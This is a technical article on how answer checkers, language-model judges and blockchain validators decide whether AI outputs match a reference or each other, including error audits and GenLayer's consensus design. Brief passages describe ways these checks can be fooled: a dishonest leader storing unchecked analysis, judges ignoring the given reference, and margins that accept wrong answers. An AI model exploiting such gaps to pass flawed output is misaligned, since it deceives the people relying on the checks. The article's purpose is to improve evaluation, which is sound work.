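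A relative margin is also meaningful only if zero means "none of the quantity". A margin of 1% around 20 °C is 0.2 degrees, but around the same temperature in kelvin it is 2.9 degrees. Decibel scales have the same problem. Tong and colleagues give full credit for a relative error of up to 1%, 0.9 for up to 5%, 0.7 for up to 10%, and nothing beyond that. If the reference is 30 dBm and the candidate is 33 dBm, the printed numbers differ by 10%, which scores 0.7, but the candidate's power is twice the reference's. An absolute margin in decibels avoids this, because each added decibel multiplies the power by the same factor.

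Tong and colleagues also give zero credit when the powers of ten differ by one or more. Read literally, that rule would reject 9.99 × 10² against a reference of 1.00 × 10³, although the two are only 0.1% apart. It is safer to use a ratio, for example by rejecting any candidate more than five times the reference or less than one-fifth of it.

**Significant figures.** A checker can accept a candidate of 6.8 for a reference of 6.79 by rounding the reference to the candidate's number of decimal places, but then "7" also passes. The rule therefore needs a minimum precision, which the question has to state. Rounding correctly to s significant figures changes an answer by at most 0.5 × 10^(1−s) of its value, which is 0.5% for three figures and 0.05% for four. A margin below that limit will reject some correctly rounded answers.

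Some questions have more than one right number. After running the benchmark, Nusrat compared the questions about shielding walls with the published report behind them and found that the questions misstated one rule and left one factor unspecified. Twelve answers marked wrong had followed the report. For one group of questions, the unspecified factor alone could make the wall 4.8% to 27.9% thinner. A margin wide enough to cover both thicknesses would also accept values in between that no method gives. It is better to list each accepted value with its own narrow margin, or to rewrite the question so that only one value is right, as Nusrat plans to do.

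A difference in sign can have the same effect. In a problem about the energy of splitting a protein pair, Xie and colleagues accept −34.2 when the reference answer is 34.2. This is reasonable only if the question doesn't specify whether the pair is splitting or forming.

### An audit of four checkers

Xin's audit, published in September 2026, measures checkers' error rates without human labels by constructing pairs of answers whose correct verdict is known in advance. Each pair consists of a reference answer and a rewrite of it. Some rewrites cannot change the answer's value, such as adding a space or writing 1/2 as 2/4, so rejecting one is an error. Others do change the value, such as adding 1, and a checker that accepts one has made a false acceptance. With 43 kinds of rewrite, 4,990 reference answers and four checkers, the audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

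Two of the checkers are configurations of the Math-Verify library. The third cleans up strings and comes from the code behind the DeepSeekMath models. The fourth, a reference design, compares strings, then numbers with a relative margin of 0.0001, then expressions symbolically.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted among the same 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
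| String clean-up | 95.2% | about 87% |
| String, number, symbol | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

Xin scores each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the range from 53.8% to 95.2% is not a comparison on identical inputs, although Xin describes it as one. The last column includes the other forms, using the paper's rejection rates, and there the string clean-up no longer scores highest because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. The two Math-Verify configurations give different results on 49.9% of the same pairs, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers seldom report.

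The choice of answers also affects the result. Xin wrote 2,000 artificial answers for the set because forms such as sets and intervals are rare in existing collections. Without them, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the string clean-up ranks just below the three-step design.

Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's false rejections. The configuration accepts the LaTeX code for the fraction 1/2 but rejects the same code followed by a full stop or a line break. The share is large partly because about half of the equivalent rewrites in the test change only whitespace or punctuation. The configuration rejects 37.2% of these rewrites and 37.5% of rewrites of sets, so sets are as much of a problem when they occur. But models often end an answer with a full stop and rarely need to write a set, and removing a full stop takes one line of code.

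The three-step design returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, usually because it could not parse them, and classified all the others correctly. If a training program gives a reward of 0 when there is no verdict, it wrongly rejects the rewrites that got no verdict.

### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The same design has a more serious fault. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

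The threshold follows from the relative margin. If the candidate is r + 1, the difference is 1, and the checker accepts when

1 ≤ 0.0001 × r, that is, when r ≥ 1 / 0.0001 = 10,000

The allowed difference is 0.9999 at 9,999, just too small to accept an off-by-one error, but it reaches exactly 1 at 10,000. In general, a relative margin t accepts an error of k for values of k / t or more. A 1% margin therefore accepts off-by-one errors from 100 upward, and the 2% price rule in GenLayer's documentation would accept them from 50. The symbolic step would have distinguished 10,001 from 10,000, but the number step had already accepted the pair.

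On average, the checker accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers. This average is not very informative because the error is systematic and depends on the size of the answer. The checker would accept none of these errors on a benchmark of small whole numbers and all of them on one with only large numbers.

Exact integers should get no margin. If the answer to a counting problem is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong. The program should remove harmless notation, such as the ".0" in "64.0", then compare the values as integers rather than as ordinary floating-point numbers, which cannot represent every whole number above about 9 × 10¹⁵.

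A whole number can be a rounded measurement, such as Everest's height of 8,849 metres, and a margin can then be reasonable. The checker can't tell a count from a measurement by the digits alone, so whoever writes the question has to label the reference as one or the other.

### Deriving a margin from the task

Developers often choose a round margin such as 1% without giving a reason. Nusrat instead derives a margin for each of ten types of calculation by measuring how much rounding alone can change a correct answer. The procedure for each type and difficulty level is as follows.

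1. Take 300 questions and multiply every decimal input by a random factor within ±0.05%, the most that rounding to four significant figures can change a number.
2. Repeat this 20 times for each question and record the largest change in the answer.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these changes, which is the value that 99% of the questions stay below.
4. Add the change that rounding the final answer can cause.
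5. Choose the smallest of five standard margins (0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%) that covers the sum.

Each type then gets one margin, based on its most sensitive level.

| Calculation | Input rounding | Final rounding | Sum | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating a treatment beam | 0.252% | 0.05% | 0.302% | 0.5% |
| Setting the machine's output for one treatment | 0.310% | 0.50% | 0.810% | 1% |
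| Radioactive decay | 0.817% | 0.50% | 1.317% | 2% |
| Dose near a source inside the body | 0.168% | 0.50% | 0.668% | 1%, widened to 2% |

Calibration questions get a narrower margin because they require four significant figures instead of three. Decay questions need a wide one because some ask how long a sample has been decaying, which depends on the logarithm of a ratio. If the activity has fallen by a factor of only 1.05, a 0.05% change in one measurement changes the calculated time by about 1%.

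In the hardest questions of the type in the last row, models have to calculate several distances and may round them before continuing. The procedure perturbs only the inputs, so it misses this rounding. Nusrat found that the rounding could change the dose by up to 1.0% and widened the margin by hand. The 99th percentile also isn't a worst case, so a few correct but heavily rounded answers could still fail.

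### Mistakes the margin catches and misses

A margin that accepts correct answers may also accept wrong ones. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a physicist could plausibly make, wrote a program for each that produces the wrong answer, and ran each program on 500 random cases at every difficulty level where the mistake applies. These tests show which mistakes the grader would detect, but not how often models make them.

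| Mistake | Margin | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the correction for distance when the beam rotates around the patient | 1% | 100% |
| Using the dose for the whole course instead of one session | 1% | 100% |
| Letting the dose fall with distance instead of distance squared | 2% | 87–99% |
| Leaving out the scatter from the patient's body | 1% | 10–46% |
| Looking up two scatter factors at each other's field size | 1% | 1% |
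| Leaving out the correction for the chamber's voltage polarity | 0.5% | 0% |
| Leaving out the correction for the electrometer, which measures the chamber's charge | 0.5% | 0% |

How often the grader rejected wrong answers depended on the size of the error relative to the margin. In 146 of the 180 combinations of mistake and difficulty level, the typical error was at least twice the margin, and the grader rejected 71% to 100% of the wrong answers. In another 26, the typical error was smaller than the margin, and the grader rejected at most 48%.

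In one of the published calibration questions, an answer can omit either of two corrections and still fall well within the 0.5% margin. The electrometer correction is 0.9984, so omitting it raises the dose by 0.16%. The two chamber readings give a polarity correction of about 1.0022, so omitting that lowers the dose by 0.22%. Omitting both changes the answer by only 0.06%, because the errors nearly cancel. Nusrat found two errors that offset each other in this way in real calibration answers from GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

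These results support a simple principle. A margin should cover legitimate variation and stay below the smallest error that matters:

legitimate variation ≤ margin < smallest error that matters

It is easy to set a margin that separates a missing distance correction from legitimate variation. Legitimate variation is about 0.8%, and the mistake changes the result by 3.0% to 6.5%, so the chosen margin of 1% falls between them.

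No margin can catch the mistake in the electrometer correction and still accept all correct answers, because catching it needs a margin below 0.16% and correct calibrations can vary by about 0.3%. The developer has to change something else, such as asking for more digits, prescribing how to round, or checking the intermediate steps. Whether this is worth doing depends on the task. An error of 0.16% is tiny compared with the margin for most of the other calculations, but someone testing whether a model follows the calibration protocol would want to catch it. When Nusrat had models check a colleague's work, the planted mistakes were all large enough to move the result outside the margin.

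The spread of the correct answers also limits how wide the margin can be. In the hardest calibration questions, the answers are so similar that one fixed guess falls within the 0.5% margin 29% of the time. For every other type and level, the best fixed guess passes at most 8% of the time. A developer can run this test before using any model. If a fixed guess passes often, the questions need more varied answers or a narrower margin.

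### How the choice of rule moves scores and rankings

Pall scored the same answers from 12 models, most released in 2024 or 2025, first with the fuzzy rule-based scorer and then with a small language model as judge. The two rankings had no positive correlation, and only one model kept its rank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 10th to 1st. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.7% both times but fell from 1st to 9th because the other models' scores rose.

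The judged ranking may still be wrong. Pall personally reviewed 174 answers on which the small judge and another judge disagreed, and agreed with the small judge on only 43% of them. The judged scores of all 12 models also lay within 7.6 points of each other, so a small change in score could move a model several places.

Pall then changed only the judge's instruction on rounding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model that the rule-based scorer had placed last, moved as follows.

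| Rounding the judge may accept | Score | Models with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95.6% | 1 |
| within 0.1% | 94.6% | 5 |
| within 1% | 92.4% | 6 |

Widening a true numerical margin can add accepted answers but never remove any, because anything within 0.1% of the reference is also within 1% of it. Yet in Pall's experiment, 11 of the 12 models scored lower at 1% than with no rounding allowed. The tolerance was a phrase in the judge's prompt, and the judge apparently responded to the change of wording in other ways. Pall concludes that rankings depend on the chosen tolerance, but the experiment provides little evidence about numerical margins. It shows how sensitive a judge can be to its instructions, which is a good reason to use a program to compare plain numbers.

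Where a program applied the margin, changing it affected scores more than rankings. Tong and colleagues compared their tiers of credit with a strict rule that accepted relative errors of at most 0.1%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 51.8% under the strict rule and 68.0% with the tiers. A system with calculation tools, built by the benchmark's own team, rose only from 79.1% to 84.6%, because its answers were usually either exact or badly wrong. Its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 27 points to 17, but it stayed first. The only change of order among the five systems compared was that ADAS, a method that designs AI agents automatically, went from 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4o under the strict rule to 5.7 points behind it with the tiers.

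Xie and colleagues tested more margins on more models, rescoring 24 models from 2025 or earlier with a relative margin that they widened step by step. Scores changed little while the margin was tight, then climbed steeply. xAI's Grok-3 rose from about 38% to 68%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from about 17% to 43%. The order of the models stayed fairly stable. OpenAI's o3 was among the leaders both at the tightest margins, with just over 42%, and at the widest, with more than 80%.

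A lead of many points can therefore remain even if the margin is poorly chosen, while a lead of one or two may disappear. The scores themselves are much more sensitive to the margin, so a figure such as 68% means little without it. The curve of score against margin can also help a developer choose a margin. If widening it from 0.5% to 2% hardly changes the score, rounding is probably no longer causing many rejections. Answers that pass only at much wider margins are more likely to contain real mistakes, which a developer can check by reading a few dozen of them.

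## How a language model compares an answer with a reference

Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics but 42% to 65% in general science, probably because more science answers are in words. A language-model judge can read an answer in any form, but its own knowledge and habits also affect the comparison, so the developer has to state the tolerance precisely enough to leave little to its judgment.

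### One judgment, step by step

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem where the task is to find f(g(f(g(f(8))))), given f(x) = √x and g(x) = x². The reference answer is 2√2. A model works through the functions one by one and ends with √8.

A program sends the judge a prompt containing the grading instructions, the question, the reference and the model's whole response. The judge first has to distinguish the final answer, √8, from the 8s that appear in earlier steps. Then it applies the tolerance. The instructions allow equivalent expressions, and the question doesn't require a simplified one. Since √8 = √(4 × 2) = 2√2, the judge returns "correct". If the question required the simplest form, the judge should reject √8. Accepting an unsimplified formula in that case is one of more than 30 typical judging errors that Liu and colleagues catalogue.

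The program can then misread the judge's verdict. One published prompt contains an instruction to return only the letter A, B or C and, a few lines later, an instruction to reply with CORRECT, INCORRECT or INVALID. A program that expects only letters would fail to read verdicts given as words, and if it treats those as rejections, it will reject correct answers.

Some developers extract the final answer from a response before sending it to the judge. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) have models put the answer between tags, and they withhold the reasoning from the judge in case it biases the verdict. If the tags are missing, their program adds "Thinking time ended. My final answer is" to the response and has the model complete the sentence.

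### What the prompt has to specify

Luo and colleagues use a minimal prompt that has the judge reply only YES or NO on whether the predicted answer is correct based on the reference. The prompt states no tolerance, so the judge must decide how close a number has to be and whether extra detail matters, while longer prompts specify both.

All four prompts that Liu and colleagues publish tell the judge that the reference is always correct and that it should not work out the answer again. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) shows why the second instruction matters. Its judges first answered each question themselves and used their own answer as the reference. They caught more wrong answers on questions they could solve, but on questions they couldn't solve, they penalised correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones.

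Language models used as judges don't always grade by the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the references with different answers and found that judges tended to fall back on their own knowledge when the new reference contradicted it. When the new reference matched that knowledge, the judges graded almost as accurately as with the original, so they could evidently follow the grading procedure.

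This also happens without tampering. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a hand check of 30 verdicts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which in the benchmark was meant to ask who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate replied that the two characters have no names, and the judge accepted this from its own knowledge, although the reference answered the intended question. One error in 30 is a good result, but with so few verdicts the true error rate could be as high as about 17%.

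The next step is to decide which differences are harmless. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) requires a candidate to contain at least as much information as the reference. The candidate may use different words, be more specific ("Labrador" for "dog") or add other correct answers. This is close to Bulian and colleagues' definition of an answer that is equivalent or better. But the same prompt tells the judge not to assess correctness, so the judge has no clear basis for checking an added answer and might accept "Canberra or Sydney". Chandak and colleagues did not test candidates that list several answers to raise the chance of a match.

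Differences in formatting usually don't matter unless formatting is part of the task. Liu and colleagues include a task to sort 17 words alphabetically. The response has commas where the reference has only spaces, which is harmless, but it is wrong because it puts "octennial" before "ocean".

For numerical answers, Chandak and colleagues allow a 1% margin. They divide the difference between the two values by their mean, so swapping the values doesn't change the result. Like other relative margins, this fails when the reference is zero, and one question in their data has the reference "0 J/K".

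The prompts from Liu and colleagues differ in the tolerance they allow. One allows 1%, two accept numbers that match "when rounded appropriately" but leave the judge to choose the precision, and one gives no margin. If the reference is 6.79, a candidate of 6.74 passes at 1% and when both are rounded to whole numbers, but fails when both are rounded to one decimal place.

The prompt should also say what to do with a response that contains no usable answer. Liu and colleagues have a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that are cut off, repeat endlessly or refuse to answer. One of their examples is a calculation about a falling drop of molten lead that stops mid-word. Counting such a response as wrong makes sense if the score should reflect what a user would get. But evaluators often cause cut-offs themselves by limiting response length, and if they count invalid responses separately, they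 can see when to raise the limit. General models are poor at using the "invalid" label. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on 81.1% of test cases when it only had to separate correct from incorrect, and on 74.4% when it also had to recognise invalid responses.

A prompt for the Everest question that covers all these points might read:

> Compare only the final height in the response with the reference, 8,849 metres. Treat the reference as correct and do not recall or look up the height. Ignore wording, and convert units before comparing. Accept any height from 8,848 to 8,850 metres. Reject a response that offers more than one height or denies the height it mentions. If the response ends before giving a height, return "incomplete".

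Small differences in such instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Liu and colleagues tested judges on the hard part of the VerifyBench benchmark, first with their own prompt and then with the benchmark's. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 78.5% to about 63%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell only from 81.8% to 78.6%. A developer who edits the prompt therefore has to measure the judge's error rate again.

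### Judging with and without the reference

To replace multiple-choice tests, Chandak and colleagues removed the options from the questions, let models answer freely, and gave a judge the correct option as the reference. They call this *answer matching*. They compared it with judging without a reference and with several kinds of multiple choice.

The first comparison used the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, with answers from a small Qwen model and the verdicts of the rule-based Math-Verify library as the truth. Agreement with those verdicts is measured by Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

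π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both checkers accept about half of the answers, a π of 0.97 means they agree on 98.5% of them, and a π of 0.72 means 86%.

| Method | Agreement with Math-Verify (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
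| Tested model marks each option true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter judge that was given the reference did much better than a 671-billion-parameter judge that was not. The smaller judge only had to check whether two expressions were equal, while the larger one had to work out the correct answer. Math-Verify supplied the labels used to score the judges, and Xin's audit found that it rejects many rewrites that don't change an answer's meaning. Some of the few remaining disagreements may therefore be Math-Verify's errors.

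No such program exists for answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded 800 answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and 792 to questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without multiple-choice options and to have one right answer, which left 493 and 126 respectively. Recent models that were given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Models judging without the reference did clearly worse, and over 80% of the errors made by the strongest of them were accepting wrong answers.

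These results show that judges match answers much as people do, but not that their verdicts are true. The human graders also compared each answer with the reference, because the questions were too specialised for them to assess without help. If a reference was wrong, a judge that hadn't seen it could be marked wrong for a correct verdict. The filter also removed more than half of the questions, including those with several right answers, where matching is hardest.

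Some tasks are easier to check without a reference. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can look for the loop directly. Comparing the answer with a reference is harder because a correct network may look nothing like the one in the reference.

All the judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can solve more of these questions themselves, so the gap between judging with and without a reference has probably narrowed on those questions, but a reference should still help wherever the judge doesn't know the answer. The tested models wrote shorter responses when they answered freely than when they saw the options, and the saving roughly covered the cost of the judge. Switching the judge among DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B did not significantly change the ranking of the tested models.

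### Prompted, trained and tool-using judges

A developer can prompt a general model or use one trained for checking. The xVerify models are small and were trained on verdicts from GPT-4o. CompassVerifier was trained on 96,832 examples. In 18,118 of them, DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten a formula in an equivalent form, and algebra software had checked the result. Another 24,294 were built around known judging errors. Adding these two groups raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version from 84.0% to 87.5%. A tool-using judge such as CoSineVerifier can also calculate or convert units before giving a verdict.

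In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared these kinds of checker with their own system, AutoVerifier, on four benchmarks of labelled answers. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.6 | 70.8 | 46.7 | 61.5 | 57.4 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 65.8 |
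| xVerify-8B (trained) | 92.0 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 92.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 89.4 |
| CoSineVerifier-4B (trained, with tools) | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 | – | 92.7 (three benchmarks) |
| GPT-5.4-Mini (prompted) | 96.3 | 90.3 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| AutoVerifier (rules, then GPT-5.4-Mini) | 96.8 | 92.4 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 93.05 |

In VerifierBench, which Liu and colleagues built, 61.2% of the answers are wrong or invalid, so a checker that rejected everything would score 61.2%. Exact match scores barely higher than that, and Math-Verify scores lower.

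The high figures probably understate how well these judges do on everyday answers. Liu and colleagues started with 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three Qwen2.5 models gave the same verdict. Responses that DeepSeek-V3 then judged consistently under several prompts went into the training data. People labelled about 5,000 of the remaining hard cases, and 2,817 of these became the test set. Liu and colleagues also left out numerical answers for which the acceptable margin was unclear, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how judges handle such margins.

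CoSineVerifier has an eighth as many parameters as CompassVerifier-32B but beat it by 3.5 to 4 points on each of the three benchmarks they share. Exact calculation may matter more than size here, although the two models were also trained differently. Formulas remain difficult for judges without tools. CompassVerifier-32B was right on 96.2% of multiple-choice answers in VerifierBench but only 79.9% of formulas.

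General models have caught up with models trained as judges. In 2025, CompassVerifier-32B scored 90.8% on VerifierBench, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small general model, now also scores 90.8%. A trained judge can still be attractive because it is small enough to run cheaply on local hardware, but it may work only with the prompt it was trained on. When Liu and colleagues gave xVerify the prompt from VerifyBench, it failed to follow the instructions at all.

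### Rules first, the model second

Many systems combine the two approaches by running a rule-based checker first and sending the judge only the answers that the rules reject. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that this order accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. The combination could also beat the judge alone, because small models sometimes overthink easy cases that a rule gets right. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) found that when an exact-match check ran first on short factual answers, a judge with 4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 235 billion, though another model produced the labels in that test.

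Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones, roughly what Gupta and Joshi list for one checker on MATH problems. Suppose also that the judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The combination accepts an answer if either checker accepts it. If their errors are independent, it rejects 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of correct answers and accepts the same 5% of wrong ones as the judge alone. J is then 0.945, compared with 0.90 for either checker alone.

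Like an extra step in a rule-based checker, the judge can correct false rejections, but it can also add false acceptances and cannot remove existing ones. It is therefore safer for the rules to return one of three verdicts (correct, incorrect or undecided) and to send only the undecided answers to the judge. The judge then cannot accept an answer that the rules have marked incorrect.

Badshah and Sajjad limit the use of judges in the same way. Two inexpensive models judge every answer, and a third votes only when they disagree. On Llama 3.1 70B's answers to one set of questions, this arrangement agreed with the human majority with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for single judges. The third model can't help when the first two make the same mistake.

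### Learning tolerances that nobody wrote down

No matter how long the prompt is, people who label answers also apply unstated conventions, such as when a number can appear without its unit. AutoVerifier is a method for recovering these conventions from a checker's errors. It starts with a general model, a prompt and 5,000 labelled examples, then repeats five steps.

1. Run the current checker on all the examples and collect the verdicts that disagree with the labels.
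2. Group these errors by type of answer and type of mistake, and drop any group that rests on a single example.
3. For each group, have a model write a *rule card*. The card states when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain, and it lists supporting examples and counterexamples, which are similar cases that the rule must not get wrong.
4. Turn the card into code if the comparison is mechanical. Otherwise, add it to the judge's prompt as guidance.
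5. Replay all the examples, and keep new code only if it decides its supporting examples correctly, gets no counterexample wrong, covers something new and causes no new error anywhere.

One card began with a question about corn genetics. The reference was the genotype AaCCRr, and a model answered AaCCrr. These genotypes describe different plants, because a capital letter conventionally marks a dominant form of a gene and a small letter a recessive one. An existing rule ignored capitalization, which is harmless for most words but made these two genotypes count as the same.

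Four other errors fell into the same group, including one with the alloy names ZCuPb30 and ZPbSn10Cu5. Under the new card, the checker had to extract the complete identifier from the end of each answer, keep its capitalization, and return "incorrect" if the two identifiers differed. It had to abstain if either identifier was incomplete or if the reference's identifier appeared anywhere in the candidate, since the model might then have given the right answer. In the replay of 4,997 examples, the code made 1,980 decisions, all correct, and the rule was kept.

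After ten rounds, Zhao and colleagues froze the rules and ran them on the four benchmarks. The code decided 2,665 of 8,295 answers (32.13%) without calling the model, and it agreed with the label every time. The model alone got 149 of those answers wrong. Rewriting the prompt raised average accuracy by only 0.26 points, and adding the code raised it by another 1.76. The most valuable group of rules dealt with invalid or self-contradictory responses, ahead of the rules for numbers and units.

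The strict replay keeps bad rules out. Of 200 candidate rules the team had saved, 20 passed every check. Without the full replay, 51 would have passed and introduced 17 errors. If a rule had only needed to work on its own supporting examples, 95 would have passed, with at least 36 errors. A few obvious shortcuts, such as accepting identical final answers, also did slightly more harm than good without these safeguards.

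AutoVerifier is about as accurate as CoSineVerifier. It averages 93.0% on the three benchmarks they share, compared with CoSineVerifier's 92.7%, and on VerifyBench it leads by only three answers in 2,000. Its more important advantage is that a person can read a rule, see which examples support it, and change it. Its weakness is that it treats the labels as correct, so if the labellers repeatedly made the same mistake, it could learn that mistake as a convention.

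### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

If 5% of a benchmark's references are wrong and the judge follows them, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, and a model that has memorised the wrong references can score higher.

The share of faulty references varies widely. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that turn questions into database queries. They also cite a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. In *TinyV*, two language models rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which also exposed three questions with wrong references.

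If the judge can overrule a reference that it classifies as wrong, the score depends partly on the judge's own knowledge, and nobody can tell which verdicts rest on the reference. The judge is also most likely to overrule correct references on the questions where its own answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues had human annotators mark an item as invalid if its reference was cut off or gave fewer answers than the question had parts. But in their prompts, they told the judge to use "invalid" only for faults in the response and not to question the reference. A judge that follows these instructions can't report a faulty reference, even an obviously faulty one.

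It is better to score answers and check references in separate passes. In the first pass, the judge scores every answer against the reference as it stands. The second pass flags suspicious references without changing any verdict. A good place to start is with questions where several strong models give the same answer but the reference differs. The models may share a misconception, so a person should check each case against a source before changing anything.

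If a reference is incomplete because the question has several right answers, Chandak and colleagues suggest listing them all, so that a candidate can match any of them. If the list would be endless, as with networks that contain a loop, the developer should replace the reference with a test of the required property. After any change to a reference, the developer has to score every model again, because the old reference may have lowered some models' scores more than others'.

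## Validators that check one another without a reference answer

A blockchain is a record that many machines share. When one machine runs a program on it, the others can typically check the result by rerunning the program and comparing the outputs byte by byte. This fails with a language model because two machines that both run the model correctly can give the same answer in different words. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for a network on which AI agents pay each other for services, therefore marks this check as unavailable for services that run a language model with random sampling.

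Switching off sampling doesn't fully solve the problem, as Thinking Machines' test with 1,000 identical requests showed. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model's responses also depend on the number and version of the GPUs, the chips that run it. In reasoning models, a tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy. Honest validators may therefore disagree about the answer itself, with no reference answer to settle the disagreement.

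### One transaction from proposal to final result

In GenLayer's network, a tolerance can replace the byte comparison. Suppose a program holds bets on a football match and needs the result from a sports website. GenLayer's *Transaction Processing* describes how the network picks a leader and voters at random, with better odds for those who have more stake (money they have deposited and can lose). The default group has five members, according to GenLayer's *Optimistic Execution Agreeing on the Unagreeable*, and developers can ask for more.

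The leader loads the web page, has its model extract the winner and the score and write a short analysis, and proposes the result. The other four validators do the same work and compare their results with the leader's. They might get the following.

| Machine | Result | Analysis | Vote if only the result must match | Vote if everything must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Team 1, 2:1 | "Team 1 won with a late goal" | – | – |
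| Validator A | Team 1, 2:1 | "A late goal decided the match" | accept | reject |
| Validator B | Team 1, 2:1 | "Team 1 beat Team 2" | accept | reject |
| Validator C | draw, 1:1 | "The match ended level" | reject | reject |
| Validator D | Team 1, 2:1 | "Victory for Team 1" | accept | reject |

Validator C loaded an old copy of the page. If only the result has to match, three of the four validators accept the leader's answer and the program can store it. If the analysis has to match too, all four reject it, and the next leader will probably fail in the same way.

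In GenLayer, validators submit encrypted votes and reveal them later, so that they can't copy each other. The leader's proposed result can't be hidden this way, because validators need it for the comparison.

According to GenLayer's *Transaction execution*, a transaction becomes undetermined only after every leader has had a turn without winning a majority. An odd number of votes guarantees a majority for or against each proposal, provided everyone votes, but five validators with five different answers would still reject every leader's proposal. The article on optimistic execution describes agreement as guaranteed because the number of validators is always odd, though it also mentions undetermined transactions.

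An accepted result becomes final only after a waiting period, which GenLayer's *Finality* describes as longer for programs that use language models or web data. During this period, anyone can appeal by putting up a bond. Under GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators join the original ones and first decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader repeats the task and the combined group reviews the result. The appellant gets a reward if the appeal succeeds and may lose the bond if it fails.

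The first appeal usually enlarges the group of validators from 5 to 11, and each further appeal roughly doubles it. It would take about eight appeals to reach the upper limit of 1,000 validators given in GenLayer's January 2026 post *Announcing Testnet Bradbury*. A larger group can correct an unlucky draw, such as three validators with old copies of the page. It helps less if the website is wrong, because the new validators will probably read the same one.

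Appeals can also affect other users. If the network reverses a result, it has to recompute later transactions that may depend on it. GenLayer warns that this includes transactions whose users paid to have all validators check them immediately.

### Five ways to state the tolerance

The developer of each program decides what counts as equivalent. GenLayer documents five kinds of check, which leave a dishonest leader different amounts of freedom.

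| Tolerance | What the validator does | Typical use | What the leader can still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | repeats the task and requires an identical result | a yes-or-no decision | nothing |
| Decision fields | repeats the task and compares only the named fields | the winner and score of a match | everything in the other fields |
| Numerical margin | repeats the task and accepts nearby values | a price or a quality score | any value within the margin |
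| Written principle | repeats the task and asks a judge whether the two answers agree | a decision with detailed reasons | any difference the judge overlooks |
| Source and criteria | gives a judge the source, the leader's answer and a list of criteria | a summary | any answer the judge finds acceptable |

Strict equality is practical more often than it seems, because the developer can restrict what the model returns. In the football example, the developer can ask for only the winner and the score, without the analysis. The program also has to put the fields in a fixed order, or two results with the same values could differ as strings.

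When validators compare only the decision fields, the program can still store the leader's analysis, but nobody has checked that analysis. A dishonest leader could report the right score and add a false story about a bribed referee, and the program would store both. Anything that later reads the record should treat the analysis as unverified output from one machine.

A written principle might require the outcome to match exactly but allow the reasoning to differ. In the GenLayer source code, the validator first produces its own answer, then sends both answers and the principle to its language model, which returns true or false. Each validator's operator can customise the prompt around the principle, which GenLayer presents as an advantage because operators can tune the prompt to their own model. However, two validators may then enforce the same principle with different strictness, and the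 developer can't see which prompts they use.

One of GenLayer's suggested principles is "numerical values within 10%". Writing such a margin in code is safer, because the judge in Pall's experiment reacted unpredictably when the margin changed. GenLayer recommends comparing fields or numbers in code if a judge proves too loose or too strict. A developer can also compare the outcome in code and leave only the reasons to the judge.

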